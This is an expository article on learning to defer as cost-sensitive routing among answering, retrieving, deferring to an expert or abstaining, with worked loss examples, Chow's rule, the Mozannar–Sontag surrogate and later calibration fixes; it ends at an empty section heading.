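# Learning to Defer as Cost-Sensitive Routing: Choosing Whether to Answer, Retrieve, Defer or Abstain

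## Four actions, one loss matrix and the best possible rule

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns whether to make its own prediction on an input or hand the input to an expert. The expert may be a person or a larger, more expensive model. Content moderation on large platforms already works roughly this way. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how an algorithm filters out the easy violations and human moderators screen the remaining posts.

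Language models have more than these two options. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, start from a medical question-answering system that someone asks about a chest X-ray. The system can take four actions: answer directly, retrieve evidence (such as similar earlier cases) and then answer, defer to a stronger specialist model, or abstain and give no answer.

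The base model is the model that answers when the system neither defers nor abstains, and the expert is whoever receives a deferred question. The router is the rule that maps each input to an action. Much of the older literature allows only two actions, keeping the base model's answer or deferring, and a router limited to these two is called a rejector.

### Putting a price on each action

To compare the actions, a designer has to put them on one scale. Jiang and colleagues add up three penalties:

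ℓ(x,a) = w_c · (1 − correct) + w_h · risk + w_k · operating cost

Here x is the input, a is the action, and ℓ(x,a) is the loss of taking that action on that input. "Correct" is 1 if the action produces the right answer and 0 otherwise, so the first term adds w_c to the loss for each error. "Risk" is 0 if the evidence supports the answer, 0.5 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 1 if the evidence contradicts the answer. For questions about images, a separate vision-language model assigns this score by checking the most specific visual claim in the answer against the picture.

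Average risk can be high even when most answers are correct. On HallusionBench, a test of visual hallucination, the base model of Jiang and colleagues answered 67 percent of the questions correctly, but its average risk was 0.70. No single answer can have a risk above 1, so the wrong answers, 33 percent of the total, can contribute at most 0.33 to that average. Many of the correct answers also contained a claim that the picture did not support.

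Operating cost measures computation, in units of one direct answer. Answering directly has an operating cost of 1, retrieving 2 because it takes an extra pass through the model, deferring 2.3 because the expert is a larger model, and abstaining 0. The standard weights (w_c, w_h, w_k) are (1, 1, 0.05). With these weights, an error that the evidence contradicts adds 2 to the loss before any computation is counted, as much as 40 units of operating cost would add. Computation therefore matters mostly when two actions are about equally likely to go well.

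Applying the formula to every input and action gives the loss matrix, with one row per input and one column per action. Filling in a row requires running every action on that input and knowing the right answer, so the matrix is available only for training and test data. Once the system is in use, the router has to choose an action without it.

### Two cases that look the same

Take two invented questions about chest X-rays, A and B. On question A the base model reports a pneumonia that the image contradicts, which costs 1 for the error, 1 for the risk and 0.05 for the computation, or 2.05 in all. With retrieval it gives a different wrong answer, one that the image neither supports nor rules out: 1 + 0.5 + 0.10 = 1.60. The expert gets it right and the image supports the answer, so only the computation remains, 0.05 × 2.3 = 0.115. Abstaining counts as an incorrect answer with no risk and no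 operating cost, so its loss is 1.00. (That is a convention, and a debatable one.)

On question B, the base model is right with or without retrieval, and the expert is also right. The loss for each of the three answering actions comes only from its computation, while the loss for abstaining is still 1.00.

| | Direct | Retrieve | Defer | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 2.05 | 1.60 | 0.115 | 1.00 |
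| Question B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.115 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.115 | 1.00 |

With hindsight, the best choice is to defer A and answer B directly, for an average loss of 0.0825. But a router works from a summary of the input. In the four main benchmarks of Jiang and colleagues, that summary is 12 to 41 numbers, including the base model's confidence, and two quite different questions can produce the same numbers. Suppose A and B do, and are equally likely. The router must then choose the same action for both, so only the average losses in the bottom row of the table matter. Deferring has clearly the lowest, at 0.115.

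The remaining 0.0325 above the hindsight figure comes from the missing information. More training will not reduce it, though a more informative summary might.

If a share p of such inputs were like question B, the expected loss of a direct answer would be 2.05 − 2p, which is below 0.115 only when p exceeds 0.9675. The base model would therefore have to be right about 97 times in 100 for a direct answer to be the better choice. The threshold is this high because the expert in this example never errs and using it adds only slightly more loss than using the base model.

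### The Bayes-optimal rule

Picking the smallest entry in the bottom row is an instance of a general rule:

a*(x) = the action a with the smallest E[ℓ(x,a) | x]

The expectation is over everything that remains uncertain given the router's information about x, such as the true answer and whether the expert will find it. This rule is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no router with the same information can have a lower expected loss. The total expected loss is an average over inputs, and the action on one input does not affect the loss on any other, so minimising the expected loss on each input separately also minimises the average.

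If a radiologist has time for only a tenth of the scans, the choices about which to defer depend on each other. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) addresses this kind of limit for two models in sequence. Under mild assumptions, capping the share of deferred inputs is equivalent to adding some fixed penalty to the loss for each deferral, so the rule keeps its form and only the penalty changes.

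Mozannar and Sontag treated deferral as cost-sensitive learning, meaning classification that assigns different penalties to different choices, before the four-action variant appeared. Their version has K + 1 actions, one for predicting each of the K possible labels and one for deferring. The four-action version has a single action for answering directly, and the base model picks the label on its own.

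The same comparison applies to other sets of actions. With several experts, as in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), the optimal decision is the label or expert with the lowest expected loss. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system chooses an expert and a piece of extra information to buy for that expert. It estimates the loss of each pair, adds the known fees and picks the pair with the smallest total.

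The rule depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows, so it serves as a target for training. It also explains two older rules.

### Chow's rule

Remove retrieving and deferring from the menu and let each wrong answer cost exactly 1. What remains is rejection learning, the oldest form of the problem, in which a classifier either picks one of K labels or declines at a constant price c between 0 and 1. Predicting the label y is wrong with probability 1 − P(y | x). The best answer is therefore the most probable label, with an expected loss of 1 − max_y P(y | x). Declining costs c whatever the truth turns out to be. So the Bayes-optimal rule is to abstain when

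1 − max_y P(y | x) > c

or, put the other way round, when the probability of the top label is below 1 − c. If declining costs 0.2, the classifier should answer only where its best label has at least an 80 percent chance of being right. (At exactly 80 percent the two options are equally good.) This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957 and again in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

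The same reasoning works when errors cost something other than 1. Suppose the clinic's system could only answer directly or abstain. A wrong answer like the one on question A costs 2.05 and a right one costs 0.05, so abstaining at 1.00 pays once the chance of error exceeds

(1.00 − 0.05) / (2.05 − 0.05) = 0.475

For questions A and B, the chance of error is 0.5, and abstaining has the lowest expected loss, 1.00 against 1.05 for the next best action. If the designer had set the weights on risk and operating cost to zero, a wrong answer would have a loss of 1, the same as an abstention, and the system could never gain by abstaining.

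Chow's formulation requires the designer to measure errors and rejections on the same scale, which is hard when an error is a misdiagnosis and a rejection takes an hour of a doctor's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares it with two formulations that avoid this requirement. The designer can fix the highest acceptable error rate among the answers given and maximise coverage, the share of inputs on which the system uses the base model's own answer, or fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which accepts inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, rejects those above it, and may choose at random at the boundary. The formulations differ only in how they set the threshold.

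### When the expert makes mistakes too

A constant loss for abstaining makes sense if what happens next is equally good for every input. But usually somebody still has to decide, and they are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017; conference version 2018) raised this objection to rejection learning and called its alternative "learning to defer".

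They illustrate it with a model that detects melanoma. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a confidence threshold would send those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system does better by keeping the model's uncertain prediction. The same reasoning applies to fairness, a main concern of the paper. If the human decision-maker is biased against some group, it may be better to defer fewer of that group's cases.

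In the notation of Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, deferring costs a fixed amount c0 for consulting the expert, plus 1 if the expert's prediction m differs from the true label y. The expected cost is c0 + P(m ≠ y | x). Comparing this with the expected error of the best available label gives the second special case of the Bayes-optimal rule, which is to defer when

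c0 + P(m ≠ y | x) < 1 − max_y P(y | x)

The rule defers when the expert's expected cost, which is its chance of error plus any fee, is below the base model's expected error. If the base model has a 30 percent chance of error on some input and the expert 10 percent, deferring is worthwhile for any fee below 0.2. With no fee, the rule uses whichever of the two is more likely to be right, which is the version Mozannar and Sontag analysed. These formulas assume that the base model picks the most probable label. For a base model that does not, Jitkrittum and colleagues put its actual chance of error on the right-hand side.

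If the expert errs at the same rate ε on every input, the left-hand side is the constant c0 + ε, and the rule reduces to Chow's rule with c0 + ε in place of c. Madras and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their own loss, so rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert's loss is constant.

The running example shows how a threshold on the base model's confidence can go wrong. If the expert instead gave a wrong answer on question A that the image contradicts, the loss from deferring on that question would be 2.115, and the mean loss from deferring over the two questions would rise from 0.115 to 1.115. Deferring would go from the best action to the worst, and retrieving, with a mean loss of 0.85, would become the best. The base model and its confidence would be unchanged, so a confidence threshold that deferred these questions before would still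 defer them.

According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, this matters less often in practice than one might expect, because confidence thresholds frequently match much more elaborate methods. They also show that thresholding gives the best possible trade-off between errors and deferrals if ranking the inputs by the base model's chance of being right produces the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the expert. This condition holds when the expert is always right.

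A specialist may be nearly perfect on some inputs and no better than a random guess on the rest. A threshold on the base model's confidence defers every input on which that confidence is low, including inputs on which the expert does worse. With noisy labels, both models are at chance on a randomly mislabelled input, so the system uses the expert without any benefit. Jitkrittum and colleagues add a change in the data between training and use, after which the base model's confidence may no longer be informative. In a talk, *Knowing what you don't know*, Narasimhan showed an artificial dataset on which Chow's rule did worse as the system deferred more.

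Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that thresholding a classifier's confidence is generally suboptimal even for plain abstention, with no experts involved, unless the classifier is Bayes-optimal. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the practice of learning a predictor and a rejector together to that argument.

### Why training uses a substitute loss

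Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss downhill. This doesn't work directly on a router's average training loss, because the slope is zero nearly everywhere. A router typically computes a score for each action and takes the action with the highest score. A small change to a parameter almost always leaves every input's action the same, so the average loss doesn't change. A slightly larger change can switch an input to another action, and the loss then changes abruptly (on question A, from 2.05 to 0.115). The loss is also non-convex, so a search can get stuck in a solution that is only locally good.

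*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) proved that a cleverer search would not do better in general, even when there are only two labels, the classifier and rejector are both linear, and some pair of them makes no errors. Linear programming solves the analogous problem without deferral in polynomial time. With deferral, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate of even 1/2 − ε, barely better than tossing a coin, for any small constant ε. The result holds unless NP = RP, which few complexity theorists believe.

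The proof turns a known hard problem into a deferral problem. The hard problem is to find two lines in a plane from examples, where a point is positive only if it lies on the correct side of both. In the deferral version, the classifier uses one line, the rejector defers every point on the wrong side of the other, and the human expert always answers "negative". The combined system then labels a point positive exactly when it lies on the correct side of both lines, so a fast method for learning to defer would also find the two lines quickly.

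Mozannar and colleagues rewrote the linear problem as a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem that commercial solvers can solve exactly. But the program needs two yes-or-no variables for every training example, and it is practical only for moderately sized datasets.

Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the true loss during training. Ordinary classifiers are trained the same way. The aim is to make few errors, but training minimises the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with the parameters, so training can follow its gradient.

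Besides being smooth, a surrogate is usually required to be consistent, meaning that minimising it exactly over all possible functions yields the Bayes-optimal rule. Without consistency, the router that minimises a smooth surrogate could be a bad one. For questions A and B, a router that minimised a consistent surrogate exactly would defer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) defines consistency formally using limits. If a surrogate is consistent, then for any sequence of predictors whose surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the true deferral loss also approaches its lowest possible value.

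Consistency is defined over all possible functions, but a real router is a linear model or a neural network of some fixed size, and the best function of that kind may be far from the Bayes-optimal rule. Mao stresses that consistency guarantees nothing for such a restricted family. It also guarantees nothing for a router that has only come close to the minimum of the surrogate loss, since the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Most researchers still treat consistency as the least a surrogate should offer. Mozannar and Sontag pointed out that the loss of Madras and colleagues is not consistent, and proposed a surrogate that is.

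## The Mozannar–Sontag surrogate

Mozannar and Sontag add deferral to an ordinary classifier as an extra class, giving it K + 1 possible actions. The network outputs scores g_1 to g_K for the K labels and g_defer for deferring to the expert. It takes the action with the highest score, and defers if g_defer ties with the best label's score.

One network therefore serves as both classifier and rejector, and training it takes hardly more computation than training an ordinary classifier. Each training example consists of an input x, its true label y and the expert's prediction m. The expert may have used information that isn't in x, such as a patient's history. Training doesn't require that information, because the loss uses only whether the expert's prediction was right.

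### From costs to a loss

Write c(i) for the cost of option i on a given example. These costs are one row of the loss matrix, here with K + 1 columns. The network converts its scores into positive shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

s_i = exp(g_i) / Σ_k exp(g_k)

The general loss on one example is then

L = − Σ_i (max_j c(j) − c(i)) · log s_i

The expression in brackets is the cost-margin weight of option i, which is the highest cost in the row minus the cost of option i. The highest-cost option has weight 0, and the lowest-cost option has the largest weight. Since −log s_i falls as s_i rises, training moves the shares towards the low-cost options.

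If there are three labels and no deferral, and the cost is 0 for the right label and 1 for each of the others, the right label has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. The loss is then ordinary cross-entropy.

Now add the option to defer, and count only errors. Deferring costs 0 if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The largest cost in the row is still 1, so the true label has weight 1, the other labels have weight 0, and deferring has weight 1 only when the expert is right. The general loss reduces to

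L = − log s_y − 1[m = y] · log s_defer

where 1[m = y] equals 1 if the expert is right and 0 otherwise. This is the deferral loss that most later papers mean when they cite Mozannar and Sontag.

When the expert is wrong, only the first term remains, and the network trains on the true label as usual. When the expert is right, both terms apply, and raising one share leaves less for the other because the shares must add up to 1. Suppose the true label has a share of 0.5 and deferral has a share of 0.3. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the expert is wrong and about 1.90 (0.69 + 1.20) if the expert is right. With a correct expert, the loss is lowest when the true label and deferral each have a share of 0.5, but it is still 1.39, even though the system would be right whichever of the two it chose.

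Both forms of the loss are convex in the scores, though not in the weights of a neural network that produces them. With base-2 logarithms, the deferral loss is an upper bound on the number of errors. If the system gets an example wrong, some other output scored at least as high as the true label. The true label's share is then at most one half, so the first term alone is at least 1.

### Why the minimum is the Bayes-optimal rule

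Let η_i be the probability that label i is correct given x, and let q be the probability that the expert is correct given x. The consistency proof has four steps.

The minimum is over all possible functions, so the scores at one input x do not restrict the scores at any other input, and we can minimise the expected loss at each x separately.

Next, average over the true label and the expert's prediction. Label i is the true one with probability η_i, and the deferral term counts with probability q, so the expected loss at x is

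− Σ_i η_i · log s_i − q · log s_defer

The expert's mistakes may depend on the true label in any way. Only the overall chance q enters the formula.

Then find the lowest point. The weights in this expression add up to 1 + q, because the η_i add up to 1. The slope with respect to the score g_i is (1 + q) · s_i − η_i, and the slope with respect to g_defer is (1 + q) · s_defer − q. A convex function is at its minimum where all its slopes are zero, which gives

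s_i = η_i / (1 + q)  and  s_defer = q / (1 + q)

The shares all have the same divisor, so the largest share corresponds to the largest of η_1, …, η_K and q. The system therefore defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the best label, which is the Bayes-optimal rule for deferral without a fee.

If an input has three possible labels with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expert is right on it 70 percent of the time, the divisor is 1.7.

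| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Share at the minimum | 0.294 | 0.176 | 0.118 | 0.412 |
| Share if the expert is right only 40% of the time | 0.357 | 0.214 | 0.143 | 0.286 |

The system defers in the first case, which gives an expected error of 0.3 instead of 0.5. With the weaker expert, it predicts label 1. The shares are smaller than the probabilities they come from (a label with a 50 percent chance gets a share of 0.294), so reading them as probabilities causes calibration problems.

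The proof for the general loss follows the same steps. At the minimum, the share of option i is proportional to the expected value of max_j c(j) − c(i). The maximum is the same for every option, so the option with the largest share has the lowest expected cost. The proof also works when the options are not labels or the costs are not 0 and 1, so it covers a fee for consulting the expert and four actions with arbitrary losses.

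The logarithm isn't essential either. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) proved that keeping the weights and replacing −log s_i with any loss that is consistent for ordinary classification, such as a squared error, gives a surrogate that is consistent for deferral.

They also proved a rate for the original version, which consistency alone does not provide. If all costs are at most 1 and the surrogate loss is within ε of its minimum, the true loss is within √(16Kε) of its own minimum. For ten labels, guaranteeing a true loss within 0.1 of its minimum requires ε to be at most 0.0000625. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* cites a much tighter bound for the deferral loss. With a single expert, that bound is 2√ε, so ε = 0.0025 is enough for the same guarantee.

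### The weight α

On an example that the expert gets right, the first term of the loss still pulls the network towards the true label. That effort may be wasted if the system is going to defer anyway. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add a parameter α, which multiplies the first term on those examples only:

L_α = − (α · 1[m = y] + 1[m ≠ y]) · log s_y − 1[m = y] · log s_defer

With α = 1, this is the previous loss. A smaller α puts less weight on fitting the label for examples the expert gets right, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest. At α = 0, the network learns to defer on every training example the expert got right and to predict the label on all the others.

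However, the loss is no longer consistent when α differs from 1. For example, suppose the weaker expert in the table is right 40 percent of the time whichever label is true. At α = 0, label 1 counts only when the expert is wrong, so its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, while deferral keeps its weight of 0.40. The minimiser therefore defers, even though the expert is right less often than label 1. On this input, it would defer to any expert who is right more than a third of the time.

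In practice, α is tuned on validation data. Retraining from scratch for each value takes a lot of compute, so Mozannar and Sontag suggest training once with α = 1 on about 80 percent of the data, then fine-tuning that model on the remaining 20 percent for each candidate α. They also suggest tuning, for each α, how far g_defer must exceed the best label's score before the system defers, and keeping the combination with the best validation accuracy.

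### Training the two parts separately

The obvious alternative is to train the classifier and the deferral decision one after the other. The classifier learns from the true labels and ignores the expert. A second model then learns to predict whether the expert will be right. The system defers on a new input if the second model's confidence in the expert is higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer. Raghu and colleagues proposed this method in 2019, and Mozannar and Sontag use it as their main comparison under the name "confidence baseline".

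The confidence baseline is also consistent, meaning that it would find the same Bayes-optimal rule given unlimited data and model capacity. The consistency theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the joint loss. The case for joint training depends on how it performs when the model is too simple or there is too little data.

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the first problem with two labels and two groups of points, where both the classifier and the rejector have to be straight lines. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, but no straight line can. In one part of that group, the boundary between the labels is a complicated curve. In another, the input doesn't contain enough information to tell the labels apart, and the expert relies on information the model doesn't have. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the labels about as well as any classifier could. Another straight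 line separates the two groups.

Training a classifier alone on all the points favors the line with the fewest errors overall, which probably fits neither group. A rejector trained afterwards can only choose between the expert and a classifier that is poor everywhere. Joint training can assign the larger group to the expert and fit the classifier's single line to the smaller group. This classifier makes more errors over all the points, but the system as a whole does as well as the Bayes-optimal rule.

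They tested the idea on simulated data. In each of 200 trials, they drew two groups of random sizes from ten-dimensional Gaussian distributions, with 1,000 points for training and 1,000 for testing. The expert used the best possible rule for one of the groups, and all the models were linear. With α = 0, the joint loss beat the confidence baseline by 6.39 percentage points on average (95 percent interval 3.71 to 9.06). It also matched an oracle that was given each point's group and trained its classifier only on the group the expert did not cover.

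With α = 0.5 or α = 1, however, the joint loss did no better than the confidence baseline, because a linear model that still has to fit the expert's group has no capacity left to adapt. So the gain here came only from a version that the consistency proof doesn't cover.

Charusaie and colleagues showed that, for a classifier with VC dimension d, there is a dataset and an expert for which separate training has an error rate at least 1/(d + 1) higher than joint training. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers of that type can label in every possible way with two labels. It is 3 for straight lines in a plane, so the difference in error rate can be at least 25 percentage points.

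The gap shrinks for richer classifiers. With the most favourable types of model, it is at most the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. Charusaie and colleagues saw the same trend on images, where the advantage of joint training fell as they enlarged the network. Although the theoretical results describe the worst case, these findings suggest that a large modern classifier gains less from training that accounts for the expert, even if it still needs to defer just as often.

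### The CIFAR-10 experiments

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, horses and trucks. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who recognises the first k classes perfectly and guesses at random on the others. With k = 5, this expert is right on 55 percent of images. They used a 28-layer network and deliberately left out the usual techniques for raising accuracy. On its own, the network was right on 90.47 percent of the test images.

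With k = 5, the joint loss at α = 1 achieved a system accuracy of 93.40 percent, compared with 92.52 percent for the confidence baseline. Over the ten values of k, the average lead was about 0.45 points with α = 1 and about 1.0 with α = 0.5. For k = 8 and k = 9, the version with α = 1 was slightly less accurate than the baseline.

They also trained a rejector to recognise the expert's k classes and defer on those. It did worse than the joint loss by 1.94 points on average. Such a rejector does not use the classifier's confidence, and with limited data it also misclassifies some images.

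The difference was much larger with little data. With 2,000 training images and k = 5, the joint loss gave 70.12 percent accuracy and the confidence baseline 62.33 percent. The joint system kept only 36 percent of the images and was right on 72 percent of those, while the baseline kept 73 percent and was right on 59 percent. The expert must therefore have been right on roughly 70 percent of the deferred images under both methods, so the baseline lost accuracy by keeping many images it should have deferred. As the training set grew to all 50,000 images, the joint system's coverage rose to 71 percent, while the baseline's stayed close to 70 percent nearly throughout.

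Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to the baseline having to train two networks, while their method trains only one. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the lead averaged 1.60 points for experts who knew between 30 and 90 of the classes.

### Why the mixture-of-experts loss never deferred

The earlier loss of Madras and colleagues takes a different route. It treats the system as a mixture of two experts, the classifier and the human, and a gate gives the probability π of deferring. The loss is

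(1 − π) · (classifier's loss) + π · (expert's loss)

On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag's implementation of this loss almost never deferred when k, the number of classes on which the expert was perfect, was below 8 out of 10. System accuracy stayed at 90.40 percent, the accuracy of the classifier alone, even at k = 7.

The gate learns never to defer because, by the end of training, the classifier's loss makes it look at least as good as the expert on every training image. A large network eventually fits all of these images, so its cross-entropy on them goes to zero. The expert's loss stays fixed, and Mozannar and Sontag set it to practically 0 for a correct answer and to −log 0.1, or about 2.30, for a wrong one. The same classifier is still wrong on almost one in ten new images.

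For k = 8 and k = 9, the gate did defer on more than half of the images about midway through training, before the classifier had fitted the data. Models saved at that point reached 94.48 and 95.09 percent, compared with 97.30 and 97.70 percent for the joint loss. By the end of training, these gates had stopped deferring too. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training the classifier and the gate on different data as a possible remedy. Their own loss has less of this problem because its second term favours deferral on every image that the expert gets right, however well the network already predicts the label.

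The mixture loss also has a flaw that more data would not fix. In the form that Mozannar and Sontag analyse, the classifier's loss is its cross-entropy, while the expert's loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. When the mixture loss is minimised, the gate compares the entropy of the label probabilities with the expert's probability of error, and these are on different scales. If the label probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is about 1.03, so the gate would defer even to an expert who is always wrong, whose probability of error is 1.

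The original method also did not let the classifier adapt to the expert. Madras and colleagues recommend blocking the gate's training signal from reaching the classifier, so that the classifier remains a good predictor on its own. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the published code does this, and the classifier in effect trains alone.

### Human annotators, tweets and X-rays

CIFAR10H contains about fifty real human answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Mozannar and Sontag drew one answer per image at random to represent an average annotator, who was right 95.22 percent of the time. They used half of these images for training and half for testing. The 50,000 ordinary training images have no human answers, so Mozannar and Sontag first trained a model to predict where the annotator would err and used its predictions for those images.

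| | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier, on kept images | Annotator, on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% | 93.18% |
| Confidence baseline | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% | 90.94% |

The joint system beat the annotator working alone by about one point, while the confidence baseline did no better than the annotator. But the joint system sent almost half of the images to a person, and the baseline sent only a fifth. The experiment did not account for the annotator's time, and doing so could change the comparison.

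A practical weakness of joint training is that computing the joint loss requires knowing whether the expert was right on every example. Separate training can fit the classifier on all the examples and use the few with expert predictions to learn when to defer. When Charusaie and colleagues removed the expert's predictions from most of the CIFAR-10 training images, separate training did better than joint training.

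The hate-speech task uses 24,783 tweets that annotators labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The expert was again simulated, and its accuracy depended on whether a language model classified the tweet as African-American English. When the expert was equally good on both kinds of tweet, the joint loss reached 93.36 percent accuracy and the confidence baseline 93.22. When the expert was worse on African-American English, the figures were 92.91 and 92.42. When it was worse on the other tweets, the baseline was slightly ahead, 90.60 to 90.42. An oracle given the expert's error rates did only a little better than either method.

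Besides accuracy on this task, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the unbiased expert. Combining the two increased it to 0.29 with the joint loss and 0.45 with the confidence baseline.

The experiment on CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest X-rays, simulated a radiologist who was more accurate on patients with a visible support device. The measure was AU-ROC, the probability that the system ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. When the radiologist was always right on patients with a device and right 70 percent of the time on the others, the joint loss gave an AU-ROC 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the confidence baseline, depending on the condition, with each method at its best coverage. The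 advantage tended to grow with the gap between the radiologist's two accuracy levels.

Three years later, Mozannar and colleagues repeated the comparison on a wider range of data, with the same learning rate and number of training rounds for both methods on each dataset. They tuned α on validation data.

| System accuracy | Joint loss (2020) | Confidence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert, k = 5 | 78.5% | 62.1% |
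| CIFAR-10H, human annotators | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| Hate speech, human annotators | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| X-rays, pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Simulated linear data | 89.1% | 91.8% |

The CIFAR-10 experiment, which shows a large lead, used a small network of three convolutional layers and a simulated expert with sharply defined strengths. Under the two-group argument, we would expect a large lead in that setting. On the four tasks with human predictions, the differences are small, and the baseline does better on three of the tasks.

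The last row is harder to reconcile with the 2020 results, because a linear classifier and a linear rejector together could have made no errors on these data. In the main version, the expert was perfect on one side of a line and right 70 percent of the time on the other, where the classifier should answer. With α = 0, the minimiser would defer on that side too, since deferral would have a weight of 0.7 and the true label only 0.3. With α = 1, the linear classifier also has to fit the labels on the expert's side, which are random. Mozannar and colleagues advise trying the confidence baseline first.

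## Where the joint surrogate falls short

Minimising the Mozannar–Sontag loss exactly, over all possible functions, gives the Bayes-optimal rule, but training a real network never minimises it exactly. Later work found that training with this loss can produce wrong estimates of how often the expert is right, weaken the classifier when the expert charges a fee, and fail to find a perfect solution that the model could represent. Adding experts can also make the whole system less accurate.

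### Expert accuracies above 100 percent

At the minimum of the loss, the deferral share is q / (1 + q), where q is the expert's chance of being right. Solving for q gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy on each input:

q = s_defer / (1 − s_defer)

In the earlier example with three labels, a deferral share of 0.412 corresponds to the expert's accuracy of 0.7. But the softmax can give deferral any share between 0 and 1, and every share above one half produces an accuracy estimate above 1. A share of 0.6, for example, produces an estimate of 1.5. Near one half, the formula also multiplies errors in the share by about four, so a network that outputs 0.48 instead of 0.50 lowers the estimate from 1.00 to 0.92.

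In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) measured how often the joint surrogate's estimate of the probability that the expert is correct exceeds 1. They trained on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75 percent of the time on five classes and 20 percent of the time on the other five. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4 percent of the test images. After they capped these estimates at 1, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, was 7.58 percent.

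The system can still defer correctly. If the expert is always right and two labels are equally likely, the shares at the minimum of the loss are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A network that gives deferral a share of 0.98 makes the same decision, and Verma and Nalisnick suspect that training often ends at solutions like this one. The error matters when someone uses the number itself, such as to tell a doctor how risky a deferred case is.

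The raw share is a worse estimate, since even a perfect expert should get a share of only 0.5. With an expert who was perfect on seven classes and guessed on three, the raw share had a calibration error of 37.15 percent, compared with 3.32 percent for the formula above.

Verma and Nalisnick's alternative is a one-vs-all loss, which replaces the single softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions. K of them are of the form "is this the right label?", and the last is "is the expert right?". With φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), the loss on one example is

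L_OvA = φ(g_y) + Σ_{i≠y} φ(−g_i) + φ(±g_defer)

where the sign in the last term is plus if the expert is right and minus if the expert is wrong. Each term is the ordinary cross-entropy for a yes-or-no question. At the minimum, each score's sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), therefore equals the probability that the answer is yes. In the example with three labels, the four outputs would be 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7. The sigmoid rises with the score, so the option with the highest score is still the one most likely to be right, and the loss is consistent.

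On the first CIFAR-10 task, the one-vs-all loss reduced the calibration error from 7.58 to 3.01 percent. Verma and Nalisnick also used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin lesion images, with a second model of 74 percent accuracy as the expert. The distance between the predicted and true distributions of expert errors was 26.72 for the softmax version and 8.02 for one-vs-all. One-vs-all did not reduce accuracy on the skin lesion, hate speech or galaxy classification tasks. The main drawback of one-vs-all is that its K label probabilities need not add up to 1.

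*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) argues that the problem comes from the symmetry of the loss rather than from the softmax. It proves that the same problem affects every loss of this type built on a symmetric classification loss, which treats all K + 1 outputs interchangeably. The label probabilities must add up to 1, but the expert's chance of being right is a separate number between 0 and 1. A symmetric loss puts them all into one distribution, and recovering the expert's chance requires a division whose result has no upper limit. Capping the result at 1 doesn't help much. If the expert is right 70 percent of the time, an estimate of 1 is still far too high, and choosing a better cap would require already knowing the expert's accuracy.

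Their asymmetric softmax uses an ordinary softmax over the K labels only, and estimates the expert's chance of being right as

exp(g_defer) / (exp(g_defer) + R)

where R is the sum of exp(g_i) over every label except the top-scoring one. This can never exceed 1. Leaving out the top label may look odd, but that label's own probability is exp(g_top) / (exp(g_top) + R), which has the same form. The expert's estimate is therefore the larger of the two exactly when g_defer is larger than g_top, and the system can go on choosing the highest score. Training adds the cross-entropy for the labels to the cross-entropy for whether the expert is right.

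### A fee for consulting the expert

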